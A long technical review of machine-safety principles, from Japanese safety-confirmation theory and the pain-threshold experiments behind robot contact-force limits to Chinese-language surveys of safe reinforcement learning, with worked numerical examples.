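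International standards for machines contain similar requirements in different words. The rules for guard-door switches listed by Omron, a manufacturer of industrial controls, call for "direct opening" contacts, which the movement of the door forces apart even if they have stuck together. IDEC's *Requirements for guards* says that protective equipment, such as a light curtain, must command a stop as soon as it detects a person. Light curtains normally rely on beams that cross the opening, so a failed lamp also stops the machine, even though the wording of the rule sounds like hazard detection.

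The Japanese researchers differ more from the standards on probability. ISO 13849 rates safety controls by how likely they are to fail dangerously. Tanaka objects that this lets designers treat stopping as one way among many to reduce risk, and argues that nobody should accept a fatal accident because it is unlikely. For accidents that cannot be compensated, Tanaka wants designers to provide the means of stopping before anything else. This is a good argument for designing in that order, but probabilities are still needed, because even the sensor with η = 0.01 leaves some dangerous failures, and a factory has to estimate how many.

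There is no known citation or committee record showing that the Japanese theory influenced the standards. Tanaka argues that the two are compatible and that the principle can be found in the standards' clauses, but two groups could reach compatible rules independently. ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, grew out of a European standard of 1991. Mukaidono, Takaoka and colleagues (2018), in a conference paper on Japan's "Future Safety Concept", write that the international standards came mainly from Europe. The documented influence runs from Europe to Japan. Umezaki, Fukuda and colleagues (2014), in *Discussion of the social system and regulations related to safety of machinery in Japan*, see benefits for Japan in adopting European safety technology and institutions. There is too little evidence to call the Japanese theory absorbed, but it does not count as a missed idea either,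 because English-language engineering already had a close equivalent in fail-safe design.

Mukaidono, a co-author of the 1987 paper, now questions whether stopping is always best. The 2018 paper criticizes fenced robots for stopping whenever anyone opens the door, whether expert or beginner. It proposes "Safety2.0", in which networked sensors exchange information about people and machines so that both can work in the same area. In a survey of certified safety assessors, 35% thought this would soon be necessary and another 56% expected it to become necessary later. The survey shows that specialists find the present approach restrictive, but not that the alternative is as safe. Networked sensors also still need a safe response when the network fails.

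### Exploration within a known safe set

Some methods of safe reinforcement learning also let an agent move only after confirming that the move is safe. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) describes an agent that starts from a few states known to be safe. It uses measurements there to infer which neighbouring states are safe, and visits only the safe ones it can return from.

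Suppose a rover can handle slopes of up to 25°, the ground beneath it slopes at 15°, and the slope changes by at most 5° per metre. Then all ground within 2 m is safe. If the rover drives 2 m and measures 18°, it can safely go another 1.4 m in any direction. The published method replaces these fixed limits with a statistical model, so its guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

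The exploration method resembles Sugimoto and Fukaya's wider monitored zone in that both use a limit on how fast something can change to extend a measurement beyond the point where a sensor made it. If the limit is wrong, either method may permit unsafe motion, for example when a person runs faster than expected or the rover meets a crevasse. However, the Japanese designs protect against broken equipment in a workspace whose layout is known, while the exploration method assumes a working, if noisy, sensor and deals with unknown surroundings. A robot that explores a building would need both kinds of protection. There is no documented link between the two lines of research.

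### Proof before deployment

Tanaka applies the principle to products as well as machines. Medicines and foods go through several checks before they go on sale, and companies recall products whose safety they can no longer confirm.

Some proposals for AI put the burden of proof in the same place. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) want developers of the most capable systems to demonstrate that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. They model this on safety cases, the structured, evidence-backed arguments used in aviation, medical devices and defence software. Their examples do not include Japanese machine safety, so this is again a similarity and not evidence of influence.

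The two kinds of permission also differ in how long they last. A light beam confirms safety continuously, so permission ends as soon as something changes. A safety case rests on tests done before release, but users may later give the system tasks that nobody tested. A missing safety case can block a release just as a missing signal blocks a movement, but a mistaken one can allow the release of an unsafe system, which Sugimoto's condition forbids. Regular reviews and the power to withdraw a system would bring the proposal closer to the Japanese principle.

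### When no signal can confirm safety

The main objection to applying the principle to learned systems is that an open environment may offer no reliable signal of safety. In a robot cell, an unbroken light beam is good evidence that nobody is in its path. A delivery robot on a pavement may instead rely on a camera and a neural network that outputs "no pedestrian". That output only means that the network has not detected a person, so if it fails to recognise someone in an unusual costume, the robot is allowed to move. For a system that writes software or gives advice, it may not even be clear what a sensor should measure, because the harm can occur much later and somewhere else.

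One approach is to look for positive evidence that a space is empty. For example, if a laser aimed at the pavement 5 m ahead measures the distance expected for bare ground, nothing blocked that ray. *The Development and Evaluation of the Laser System Safety Equipment* (Umezaki, 2002) describes a laser sensor for large work areas that compares patterns to confirm both that nobody is present and that the sensor is working normally. The sensor divides its field of view into three areas, one for each check and one that is unidentified. This approach works best where the background is known and stays the same, so it suits a factory or warehouse better than a street.

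Another reply is to leave the learned system out of the safety function. Sugimoto and Fukaya wrote in 1990 that a fuzzy controller, which works with approximate rules, could issue a machine's commands, because only the gate that permits motion has to be fail-safe. A neural network could replace the fuzzy controller. It might choose bad movements, but the machine would not carry them out without separate confirmation of safety. This is a strong answer for an industrial robot that can safely stop.

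This principle is weaker where stopping is itself dangerous. Sugimoto and colleagues exclude aircraft in flight and vehicles that cannot brake suddenly, and say that these require a separate analysis. Shibagaki (2021), in a doctoral thesis at Nagaoka University of Technology, distinguishes machines with one fixed safe state from those whose safe state varies. A car on a motorway is of the second kind. It would need confirmation that it could still reach a safe stopping place, and would have to start moving towards one before that confirmation ran out. Tanaka is stricter about systems, such as nuclear power stations, that have no dependable way to stop before an irreparable accident, and says that it is hard to permit their operation at all from the standpoint of safety engineering.

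Japanese guidance on machine learning relies on a different kind of evidence. The *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline*, first published by the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology in 2020, asks developers to analyse the situations a system will face, check that the data cover them, and test the trained model's accuracy and stability. This can make dangerous errors rarer, but it does not produce a signal that stops when the model is wrong. Version 1.1 of the Japanese government's *AI Guidelines for Business*, from March 2025, is voluntary, so it does not make proof of safety a condition of release either.

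## Limits on robot speed and contact force: Japanese, Korean and German experiments

A robot cannot hand a part to a worker if it may move only while a signal confirms that nobody is within reach. For people and robots to share a space, designers have to allow some contact and know how hard it may be. In the 1990s, a Japanese group that included Noboru Sugimoto, who had helped develop the safety-confirmation theory, investigated this by pressing a metal disc against volunteers until it hurt. German institutes later made similar measurements on more people, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) used pain thresholds to set limits for industrial robots.

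### Speed, force, pressure and energy

Speed is the easiest quantity for a robot to control, but a heavy arm does more harm than a light one at the same speed. Force is closer to what a person feels. Pressure, which is force divided by contact area, matters when the robot has edges. A force of 100 N spread over 50 cm² produces 2 N/cm², while the same force on a corner of 0.5 cm² produces 200 N/cm². Transferred energy combines speed and mass, and a designer can calculate it before contact.

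ISO's technical specification ISO/TS 15066 (2016) supplements ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. It distinguishes quasi-static contact, which clamps part of the body between the robot and another object, from transient contact, in which the person can recoil. In *Human-Robot Collaboration*, Behrens and Pliske (2019) explain that the permitted force is the pressure limit times the contact area, up to the force limit. They propose clamping limits of 60 N/cm² and 100 N for the forearm muscle, so the force limit applies once the contact area exceeds about 1.7 cm².

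### Pressing a disc against sixteen people

The group included Yamada of the Toyota Technological Institute, Suita of the carmaker Toyota, and Sugimoto and Ikeda of the Research Institute of Industrial Safety. They published their measurements in Japanese in 1997 in the *Transactions of the Japan Society of Mechanical Engineers*. *Evaluation of Human Pain Tolerance for Human-Oriented Robot Design* (Ikeda and Sugimoto, 1998) is an expanded version, also in Japanese, whose English abstract includes the main results for steady pressure.

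The 16 subjects were men and women from their teens to their fifties. A compressed-air cylinder pushed a 10 mm wide brass disc against 12 places on the body, and a sensor behind the disc recorded the force. Each subject held a switch that made the disc retract. The average force of the disc when subjects pressed the switch ranged from 65 to 146 N across the 12 sites, and the lowest ranged from 13 to 46 N.

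It is not entirely clear what these forces represent. Ikeda and Sugimoto distinguish the threshold at which pain begins from tolerance, the most pain a person will accept, and set out to measure tolerance. But they write in one passage that the subject presses the switch when they feel pain, and in another that the subject presses it when they reach the limit of what they can endure. The forces at those two points could differ a great deal.

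Ikeda and Sugimoto chose pain as a warning signal partly because earlier research had described it as stable, with little variation between people. Their own results do not support this. At every site, the highest force a subject accepted was at least 133 N and the lowest was at most 46 N, so the least sensitive subject accepted at least 2.8 times as much force as the most sensitive.

The impact tests involved 13 men and three sites on the body, including the inner upper arm and the front of the thigh. A compressed-air cylinder struck once a second with increasing strength, and a swinging hammer delivered blows too short for the cylinder to produce. The men accepted more force when the blow was brief. Suita (2021), in the doctoral thesis *人と安全に共存・協働するためのロボットシステムと実生産ラインへの応用に関する研究*, puts the lower edge of the results at about 50 N for contacts shorter than 0.05 seconds and about 10 N for those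 longer than 0.1 seconds. These figures are averages over the duration of the blow, so the peak forces were higher.

### A robot designed around the results

The group then built a robot arm to stay within these limits. Suita describes a simulated collision with an effective mass of 3 kg moving at 0.6 m/s, which has a momentum of 1.8 N·s. With an aluminium surface, the contact lasts 0.01 seconds, so stopping the arm takes an average force of 180 N. With hard urethane, it lasts 0.08 seconds, and the average force falls to about 23 N. A soft cover reduces only the force of the initial impact. If the motors keep pushing, the force on a trapped person rises again, so the robot also detected contact from the torque of its motors and stopped within 0.1 seconds.

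The design limit was 50 N, five times the lowest tolerated force of 10 N. The group multiplied by five because body parts pressed against a glass plate touched it over at least 363 mm², which is 4.6 times the area of the disc. This assumes that tolerable force grows in proportion to area, but Behrens and Pliske's later measurements suggest that it grows more slowly. A foam-covered disc 30 mm across had 3.6 times the area of a metal block 14 mm square, but the average clamping force at which pain began was less than three times as high at every site, and only 1.6 times as high on the forearm muscle. The 50 N limit was therefore probably too high for the most sensitive people. In contact tests with people, the robot stopped at about 20 N, which left some margin.

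English-speaking engineers could follow most of this work. The group presented its robot at an international conference in 1995 and published further articles in English in 1996 and 1997, including one in the *Journal of Robotics and Mechatronics* on pain tolerance and its use in design.

### A Korean limit for people who teach robots

Even when a robot is fenced off, someone has to go inside the fence to teach it new movements or repair it. Unlike the pain experiments, *Safe Speed Limit of Robot Arm During Teaching and Maintenance Work* (*Journal of the Korean Society of Safety*, 1993) examines how slowly an arm must move for a person to react before being hit.

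The researchers simulated emergencies with a multi-jointed robot and measured how quickly operators responded. The type of failure, the joint that moved and the speed of the arm all significantly affected reaction time. Operators reacted fastest and most consistently to the joint that extended or bent the arm towards the workpiece. Reaction times rose slightly with speed. The researchers derived a speed limit of about 25 cm/s from the distance the arm travelled before it stopped.

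If a person takes 0.5 seconds to react and the machine takes another 0.1 seconds to stop, an arm moving at 25 cm/s travels at most 15 cm before stopping. At 1 m/s it travels up to 60 cm, which may be farther than the person can move away. Even a slow arm can crush someone who has no room to retreat.

The Korean figure matches the 250 mm/s limit that Suita gives for robot teaching. The Korean study's English abstract describes the work as a check on limits that earlier researchers had proposed, so the study is better evidence for an existing rule than for the idea that the rule originated in Korea.

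### German maps of the pain threshold

Larger pain experiments began in Germany, funded by the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV). DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* describes a study led by the University of Mainz that ended in 2014. The researchers pressed a probe against 29 sites on 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66 until the pressure became painful. The median force was 15 N at the chewing muscle and 58 N at the pad of the index finger on the weaker hand. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds, while age made little difference.

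The Fraunhofer IFF, a research institute in Magdeburg, also tested impacts. Its subjects wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they would not tense their muscles before a blow. A pendulum hit each body site slightly faster each time until the subject said "stop". Clamping tests used a hand-cranked probe. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens et al., 2022) covers 112 subjects and 28 body sites. Physicians ruled out tests on the neck muscle because a blow there could affect nerves that control vital functions.

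These are some of the results and proposed limits in Behrens and Pliske's report. The forces are for blunt contact, and the last two columns compare clamping pressures for a metal block with rounded edges.

| Site | Clamping force: median, limit (N) | Impact force: median, limit (N) | Pressure limit from Mainz (N/cm²) | Pressure limit from Fraunhofer (N/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle | 22, 50 | 48, 70 | 110 | 30 |
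| Forearm muscle | 76, 100 | 130, 170 | 190 | 60 |
| Palm, weaker hand | 100, 160 | 236, 360 | 260 | 70 |
| Pelvic bone | 68, 100 | 116, 150 | 210 | 240 |
| Thigh muscle | 106, 160 | 155, 220 | 250 | 80 |

The limits are above the medians because ISO/TS 15066 and the German guidance set them at the third quartile of the measured thresholds. In about three tests out of four, the volunteer felt slight pain at or below that force. A robot working at the limit will therefore hurt most people slightly. The Japanese group had instead drawn its curve below the lowest values it measured.

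The two German groups also disagree about pressure. Behrens and Pliske used the same clamping device as Mainz and found similar forces but much lower pressures at most sites, so they doubt that the Mainz values represent real pain thresholds. Their control group had only about ten people, but they report that a South Korean study completed in 2019 had similar results. The combined figures also cast doubt on the Mainz pressures, because the chewing muscle would tolerate 110 N/cm² when clamped but only 50 N/cm² in a brief impact, while force measurements in both Japan and Germany show that people accept more force in a short contact.

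### How the experiments entered the standards

ISO/TS 15066 lists nine works in its bibliography. They include the Japanese group's English conference paper of 1995 and Japanese-language article of 1997, the Mainz report, a first Fraunhofer study of 2014 and German recommendations for workplaces with collaborative robots. The bibliography omits the Japanese group's English journal articles and the Korean study of 1993. It also omits *Measurement of Human Pain Tolerance to Mechanical Stimulus of Human-collaborative Robots* (Saito and Ikeda, 2005), a later Japanese study that both Fraunhofer publications cite.

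The Japanese idea of using pain as the limit for contact with robots therefore counts as absorbed, and it was absorbed through a paper written in Japanese. Suita says that the ISO working group began its deliberations on the basis of this research. But Suita took part in the work, and the bibliography confirms only that the committee knew of it. The numbers came from elsewhere. According to Behrens and colleagues, the clamping pressures came from Mainz, while the committee estimated the other limits from the literature and regarded them as preliminary.

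The Korean study's absence from ISO/TS 15066 is weak evidence that it was neglected, because the specification covers contact during shared work, while the study covers reaction times during teaching, for which a limit already existed.

In 2025 ISO moved most of the specification's requirements into the revised ISO 10218-2. BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the British edition, lists the contact limits in Annex M and methods for checking them in Annex N. Both annexes are informative, so they give guidance rather than set requirements, but the main text includes a clause on verifying biomechanical limits. The revision also drops the term "collaborative robot" because the same arm may be acceptable with a padded gripper but dangerous with a knife, so designers have to assess the whole application.

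### From a permitted force to a speed

A robot cannot measure the force of a collision before it happens, so the designer converts the limit into a speed. The simplest model treats the person's tissue as a spring of stiffness k between two masses. At the moment of greatest compression, the spring has absorbed all the energy of the relative motion:

½μv² = F²/(2k), so v = F/√(kμ),

where F is the permitted force, v the speed at contact and μ the reduced mass, given by 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H for a robot of effective mass m_R and a body part of mass m_H.

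If the robot's effective mass is 6 kg, the forearm's is 2 kg and the stiffness is 40,000 N/m, the reduced mass is 1.5 kg. With Behrens and Pliske's impact limit of 170 N for the forearm muscle, the highest permitted speed is 170/√60,000, or about 0.69 m/s, and the transferred energy is 0.36 J.

The result depends heavily on the circumstances:

| Change | Permitted force | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
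| None | 170 N | 0.69 m/s |
| Soft cover with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m | 170 N | 1.55 m/s |
| Forearm resting against a table | 100 N | 0.20 m/s |

With the cover, the two springs in series have a combined stiffness of 8,000 N/m. When the arm is against the table, it cannot recoil, so the calculation uses the full 6 kg and the lower clamping limit applies. The robot must also stop pushing, because the model includes only the energy of its motion, not the continuing force of its motors.

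Behrens and colleagues planned their pendulum tests with a similar model, which they call a considerable simplification. Real tissue stiffens as it compresses and resists fast movement. The calculation suits a first design, but the finished robot still needs to be measured with a force sensor.

### Contact limits in robot learning

A constrained MDP limits only the average cost, so if a designer counts each contact above the permitted force as a cost, the constraint would still allow some of these contacts. This may be acceptable in a simulator, but not in a factory that has promised to keep every contact below the limit.

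A safety filter is a better match because it acts on each movement. In the forearm example, it would reduce a proposed speed of 1 m/s to 0.69 m/s whenever a person might be within reach. It would have to recalculate this limit as the robot arm moved, because the arm's effective mass depends on its posture. It would also need to detect which part of the body was nearby. If it could not distinguish a face from a hand, it would always have to use the lower limit.

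The energy limit can also serve as a control barrier function, h = 0.36 − ½μv². At 0.5 m/s, h is about 0.17 J, so with α = 2 the condition ḣ ≥ −αh limits the robot's acceleration to about 0.46 m/s². The permitted acceleration falls to zero as the speed approaches the limit.

Yang and colleagues' humanoid robot learned to work without its filter, but that filter kept it away from obstacles and did not limit contact force. When a robot works beside a person, there is a strong reason to leave the filter running.

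### Pain, injury and the people missing from the tests

Some critics think that setting the limit at the onset of pain would restrict robots too much, as Demaitre (2016) reports in *Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research*. In Behrens and Pliske's first tests, the forces that caused pain were far below those that cause severe injury, so a higher limit might still prevent serious harm and let robots work faster. But employers would then be knowingly exposing workers to repeated pain.

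Pain does not always come before injury, either. The Mainz researchers recorded 16 bruises in 12,047 measurements, or about one in 750, even though subjects could stop each test when it began to hurt. The bruises were minor, but a worker may touch a robot many times a day. The neck is a more serious exception, because a blow there might harm nerves regardless of how much it hurts. Behrens and Pliske estimated its limit by multiplying the value for the chewing muscle by 1.1, the ratio of the average thresholds that Mainz had measured under clamping. For impacts, this estimate is a guess about comfort and provides no evidence about nerve damage.

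Small samples are a particular problem for the Japanese results, which depend on the lowest values. A random sample of 16 people has a 44% chance of including nobody from the most sensitive 5% of the population, compared with 0.6% for a sample of 100. Later studies were larger but often unbalanced. A Korean team that repeated part of the Mainz study in 2019 tested 90 men and no women. Behrens and colleagues found that men's and women's results differ for some parts of the body, but they did not test the chest muscle in women, so their limit for that site comes from men alone.

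The German and recent Korean studies did not include children or people well past retirement age. Fraunhofer accepted people aged 16 to 67, and *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact* (2022), another Korean study, accepted people aged 19 to 59. All participants had to be healthy, and DGUV warns that the Mainz results do not readily apply to sick people.

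For factories, this is partly deliberate. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the catalogue entry for the revised standard, excludes service robots, consumer products and any place open to the public or to adults who do not work there. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers service robots. A manufacturer that used the factory limits for a home robot would be applying them to toddlers and frail people. These experiments did not measure such people's pain thresholds, and forces that a healthy worker would hardly notice may injure them.

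## Safe reinforcement learning in Chinese-language journals

A robot with a force limit still needs a way to learn without exceeding it. Two Chinese-language surveys review methods for this. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and Cheng, 2023) covers the whole field, from driving to medicine. *Safe reinforcement learning and its applications in robotics* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) focuses on ground robots and drones. Leading Chinese groups publish their main algorithms in English, so readers who don't know Chinese are more likely to miss industrial studies and surveys than the algorithms themselves.

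### Three classes of method

Wang and colleagues start from the constrained MDP. A hard limit keeps the cost of every step below a threshold, while a soft limit applies only to the expected discounted total cost. When each step is either safe or unsafe, they give an unsafe step a cost of 1 and end the trial there. They interpret the expected total cost as the probability of an unsafe step, which is exact only without discounting.

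They sort the methods into three classes:

- Changing the learning process restricts what the agent may try, using a model of the environment, human knowledge, or neither.
- Changing the objective brings the cost into what the agent optimises, through a Lagrangian penalty or a limit on each update.
- Offline learning trains the agent on recorded data, without exploration.

A Lagrangian method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and raises λ for as long as the cost exceeds the limit. If the cost is 0.06, the limit is 0.02 and the step size is 10, λ rises by 0.4 per update. The agent can keep breaking the limit until λ is large enough, which explains the "no" in this summary of the survey's ratings:

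| Method | Safe during training | Safe in use |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the learning process | yes | yes |
| Lagrangian penalty | no | yes |
| Limited updates (trust region) | yes | yes |
| Offline learning | yes | no |

The survey's text contradicts several of these ratings. A method that imitated human interventions in Atari games could not rule out dangerous actions, and it might need over a year of human supervision in complex environments. A trust-region method does not ensure safety during training. The offline class includes "jump-start" learning, in which the agent goes on to explore, so methods in this class are not automatically safe during training.

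### Correcting actions, limiting updates and learning from records

The safety layer that Dalal and colleagues proposed in 2018 changes the learning process. The program learns from earlier data how each action affects a safety signal at the next step. If a proposed action would push the signal over its limit, the layer makes the smallest correction that prevents this. A safety filter does the same, but it uses a known model instead of a learned effect. Suppose a tank is filled to 0.85 m, the limit is 0.90 m, and each unit of inflow adds 0.1 m. A proposed inflow of 0.8 would raise the level to 0.93 m, so the layer reduces it to 0.5. Wang and colleagues point out that the method assumes a correction at one step is enough. The correction comes too late if water keeps flowing for several steps after the valve closes.

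In *面向主动配电网的安全多智能体深度强化学习电压优化控制*, Mei, Kou and colleagues (2023) add a safety layer to agents that control voltage in an electricity grid. They calculate how the voltage at each point responds to changes in reactive power, and use the result to correct the agents' actions during both training and use. In a simulated network with 33 nodes, the agents met the voltage limits. Compared with a standard multi-agent method, they reduced power losses by 4.18% and control costs by 70.5%.

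Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, changes the objective. At each update, the agent estimates how small changes to its policy would affect the return and the cost. It chooses the change with the largest predicted gain in return that stays within the cost limit and keeps the new policy close to the old one. It then checks the result against its data and shortens the step if necessary.

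Suppose the stairs give a slightly higher average return than the ramp, but the robot's cost limit allows it to use them on at most half its trips. If it uses them on 40% and one update can change this by 15 percentage points, maximising return alone would raise the share to 55%, but CPO stops at 50%. If an earlier error has left the robot at 70%, CPO lowers the share to 55% regardless of return. That is still over the limit, so the "yes" for training safety is only approximate.

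Wang and colleagues also make a small error in describing CPO when they write that it uses second-order approximations of the return and the cost. In the original paper these approximations are linear, and only the measure of distance between the two policies is approximated to second order. The large matrix that they criticise for the computation it requires comes from this distance measure.

In offline learning, an agent that overestimates an action missing from its records cannot try the action and discover the mistake. Batch-constrained Q-learning, which Fujimoto and colleagues published in 2019, considers only actions similar to the recorded ones, so the agent stays close to past practice even if that practice was unsafe.

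Constraints penalised Q-learning (CPQ), which Xu, Zhan and Zhu published in English in 2022, adds a safety limit. The agent estimates future reward and future cost separately, and deliberately raises the cost estimate for unfamiliar actions. When it updates the reward estimate, it counts any next action with too high a cost as worth zero. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and the agent compares three next actions:

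| Next action | Estimated value | Estimated cost | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and cautious | 50 | 0.02 | 50 |
| Familiar and risky | 80 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar | 120 | 0.05, raised to 0.40 | 0 |

The rule works only if values are never negative, because otherwise an unsafe action worth zero could rank above a safe one with a small loss.

The survey's strongest industrial example is also offline. In another English-language paper, Zhan and colleagues trained an agent on the operating records of coal-fired power stations. They used a cost estimate to enforce safety limits and a learned simulator for restricted exploration. In tests at four large Chinese plants, the agent improved combustion efficiency and reduced pollution.

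### Five benchmarks

Wang and colleagues recommend five sets of test tasks:

| Benchmark | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Safety Gym, from OpenAI | Simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push objects |
| safe-control-gym, from the University of Toronto | A cart with a pole, and small drones, hold steady or follow a path despite disturbances |
| SafeRL-Kit | Simulated cars obey a speed limit or drive on varied roads |
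| D4RL | 42 tasks with recorded data, including mazes, robot arms and driving |
| NeoRL, from the Chinese company Polixir | 52 tasks with data from cautious policies, including industrial control, share trading and sales promotion |

D4RL and NeoRL measure the return but set no separate safety limit, so they can show how well an agent learns from records but not whether it would be safe in use. NeoRL's cautious data are still useful because they resemble the records of a real plant, where operators rarely try extreme settings.

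### What each classification includes and leaves out

García and Fernández's 2015 survey separates methods that change the optimisation criterion from methods that change exploration. Wang and colleagues credit the survey as an inspiration and use its definition of the field, so in this case Chinese research adopted an English-language framework.

In their 2022 review, Gu and colleagues separate methods that use a model of the environment from those that do not. They organise the review around five questions: how to find a safe policy, how much data this takes, which applications exist, which benchmarks to use, and what problems remain.

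| Topic | García and Fernández | Gu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main division | criterion or exploration | with or without a model | process, objective or offline |
| Risk criteria | central | not a main class | almost absent |
| Stability theory | not a main class | not a main class | a heading under environmental knowledge |
| Offline learning | not a main class | not a main class | one of three classes |

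Making offline learning a main class highlights a practical option for factories, which often have years of records but cannot allow random experiments. It also stretches the meaning of "safe", because most offline methods have no safety limit.

Wang and colleagues divide the objective into Lagrangian and trust-region methods, which leaves no place for variance penalties or return distributions. CVaR appears mainly in an entry on Lagrangian methods. Someone who learned the subject from this survey would hardly know about risk-sensitive learning.

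Stability theory is much easier to find. A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number, like stored energy, that falls as the system approaches its target. If the number is the square of the temperature error, an action that reduces the error from 10 degrees to 8 lowers the number from 100 to 64. An agent restricted to such actions will bring the temperature back towards the target, whereas a barrier function only keeps it within the permitted range.

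The survey's section on barrier functions groups two methods together. The first adds a penalty to the agent's objective that grows without limit near the boundary of the safe set. The second changes the agent's action using a function that is zero at the boundary, as in safety filters built on Nagumo's theorem. Only the second method blocks an unsafe action regardless of the reward.

Zhang and colleagues group recent methods into constrained policy optimisation, barrier functions, safety filters and adversarial training, in which an opponent disturbs the agent while it learns. These groups overlap, since many filters use barrier functions, but they match the components a robot designer might choose. The paper is also harder to trace because the English citation on the journal's website gives the journal's name as *Control Theory and Technology*, which is a different, English-language journal.

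### Learning to run a distillation column

A distillation column separates liquids by boiling them. Vapour rises from a heated base, cools at the top and partly flows back down as reflux, while the operator draws product from the side. Changing one flow affects the others, so a careless experiment can spoil the product or empty the base. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Safety Mechanism for Industrial Process Control*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) train five cooperating agents on a simulated column that purifies ethylene glycol, a raw material for polyester and antifreeze. The agents control the steam to the boiler, the reflux, the flows from the base and side, and the temperature of the side product after cooling.

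The safety mechanism uses the liquid level in the column's base and the purity of the product to correct the agents' proposed actions before the simulated column carries them out. For example, if the level is low and an agent proposes to draw 8 tonnes an hour from the base, a mechanism of this kind might reduce the flow to 6 tonnes an hour so that the level can recover.

The program stores both the proposed 8 tonnes and the executed 6 tonnes, so the agent can learn the effects of the real action and treat the 2-tonne gap as a sign that its proposal was unsafe. If the program stored only the proposal, it would attribute the safe result of 6 tonnes to 8, which would encourage the agent to propose 8 again. Storing only the executed action would give correct value estimates but leave no record that the proposal had been corrected. Liu, Huang and colleagues use the record of interventions to constrain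 later policy updates. They also use relative entropy (KL divergence) to keep each new policy from moving too far from the previous one.

After 40 days of training, output was 5.72% higher than under human operation and average net profit was 49.26% higher, with purity always within its limit. Profit can plausibly rise much more than output because it is what remains after costs. If the extra product sold at the usual price and total costs did not change, the original profit would have been about 11.6% of revenue. Lower energy use could produce the same profit gain from a different starting margin.

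These results all come from a simulation. A real column has faulty sensors, delays and changing raw materials, and a simulator that leaves them out will overstate what the safety mechanism can prevent. The two gains also do not show whether the agents would beat model predictive control, a common method in chemical plants. Purity is mainly a matter of product quality, so the mechanism protects against only some of the ways a column can become dangerous.

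CBF-RL is a close English-language equivalent of this combination of a filter and a record of its corrections. Its reward favours proposals that need no correction. The learning method had also appeared in English in 2023, in work that Yunduan Cui co-wrote, under the name multi-agent continuous dynamic policy programming. The abstract of the 2026 paper translates the same Chinese term as "dynamic strategy planning", so a search for the earlier name could miss the industrial application.

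### Adaptive dynamic programming with limits

Control engineers often start with a cost to minimise instead of a reward to maximise. Adaptive dynamic programming (ADP), which the American researcher Paul Werbos proposed, learns an approximate solution to the Bellman equation for such problems. Suppose a machine's error x changes to x + u after an input u, and each step costs x² + u². Starting from an estimated future cost of zero, the program repeatedly calculates

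Vₖ₊₁(x) = minᵤ [x² + u² + Vₖ(x + u)].

The estimates are x², 1.5x², 1.6x², 1.615x² and so on, approaching 1.618x². The best input is then −0.618x. For a machine with more complicated motion, V has no simple formula, so one neural network (the critic) approximates V and another (the actor) approximates the best input.

Real motors and valves have limits. In continuous time, with a simple quadratic charge for the input, the best unlimited input may be −V′/2, where V′ is the slope of the future cost. Replacing the quadratic charge with one that rises steeply near the limit λ changes this to

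u = −λ tanh(V′/2λ).

With λ = 1, a slope of 1 gives −0.46 instead of −0.5, and a slope of 6 gives −0.995 instead of −3. The controller can approach its limit but never exceed it. Abu-Khalaf and Lewis used this construction in a 2005 English-language paper.

Limits on the state require a different method. Wang and colleagues describe a 2020 English-language paper by Yang, Vamvoudakis and colleagues that uses a barrier function to transform the state. For example, a position x between −1 and 1 could be transformed into s = log((1 + x)/(1 − x)). Then x = 0.9 gives s = 2.9, x = 0.99 gives s = 5.3, and s goes to plus or minus infinity as x approaches 1 or −1. A controller that keeps s finite therefore keeps x inside its limits.

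Chen, Cui and Wang (2024), in *Safety Optimal Tracking Control Algorithm and Robot Arm Simulation*, add a barrier function, weighted by a coefficient, to the cost. Their simulated two-joint arm learned to follow a path without a known model of its motion, and its tip stayed inside the safe area. The result is optimal for the combined cost, so a larger coefficient may keep the arm safer but make it follow the path less closely. Marvi and Kiumarsi had published a similar combination in English in 2021. Wang and colleagues warn that a designer must choose the barrier function's weight by hand and that a poor choice may miss the best solution.

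Chinese researchers have contributed heavily to ADP, and much of this work is available in English. A publication list from Macau University of Science and Technology shows that Qinglai Wei co-wrote a Chinese book on iterative ADP in 2015, then English books on ADP in 2016 and 2019. *Reinforcement learning and adaptive/approximate dynamic programming* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) surveys both subjects in Chinese and extends them to systems with several agents. Covering the two together is useful because researchers in machine learning and control often publish the same kind of algorithm under different names.

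### Assessing safety while a system runs

Fault diagnosis would find nothing wrong with a drone that has no broken parts, even if a strong wind put it in danger. Real-time safety assessment instead uses current measurements to estimate how safe a system is under its present conditions. *Real-time Safety Assessment Techniques of Dynamic Systems* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with classical assessment, which engineers mainly carry out at the design stage. Real-time assessment needs less prior knowledge but more computing power, and it usually covers individual components instead of the whole system.

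He and colleagues classify methods by whether the environment is stationary, meaning its statistical pattern stays the same, and by whether the assessment model is explicit or implicit. They find many studies that use deep learning or state-space models in stationary conditions, but very few in changing ones. This is a serious gap for equipment that ages or moves between climates.

Suppose a program classifies readings from a pump as safe, doubtful or dangerous. As the pump wears, a vibration that was once harmless may become a sign of danger. An engineer cannot label thousands of new readings, so an active-learning program selects only those it classifies with the least confidence for labelling, then updates its model. However, a change in the pump can also make the program misclassify readings with high confidence, and it would not select those. Checking some readings at random would help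 catch such errors.

An assessment could trigger a switch to a safety policy, as the risk estimate does in the Hyogo group's two-wheeled robot, or prompt an operator to intervene, but it does not itself choose an action. He and colleagues also include barrier functions, which connect assessment directly to control.

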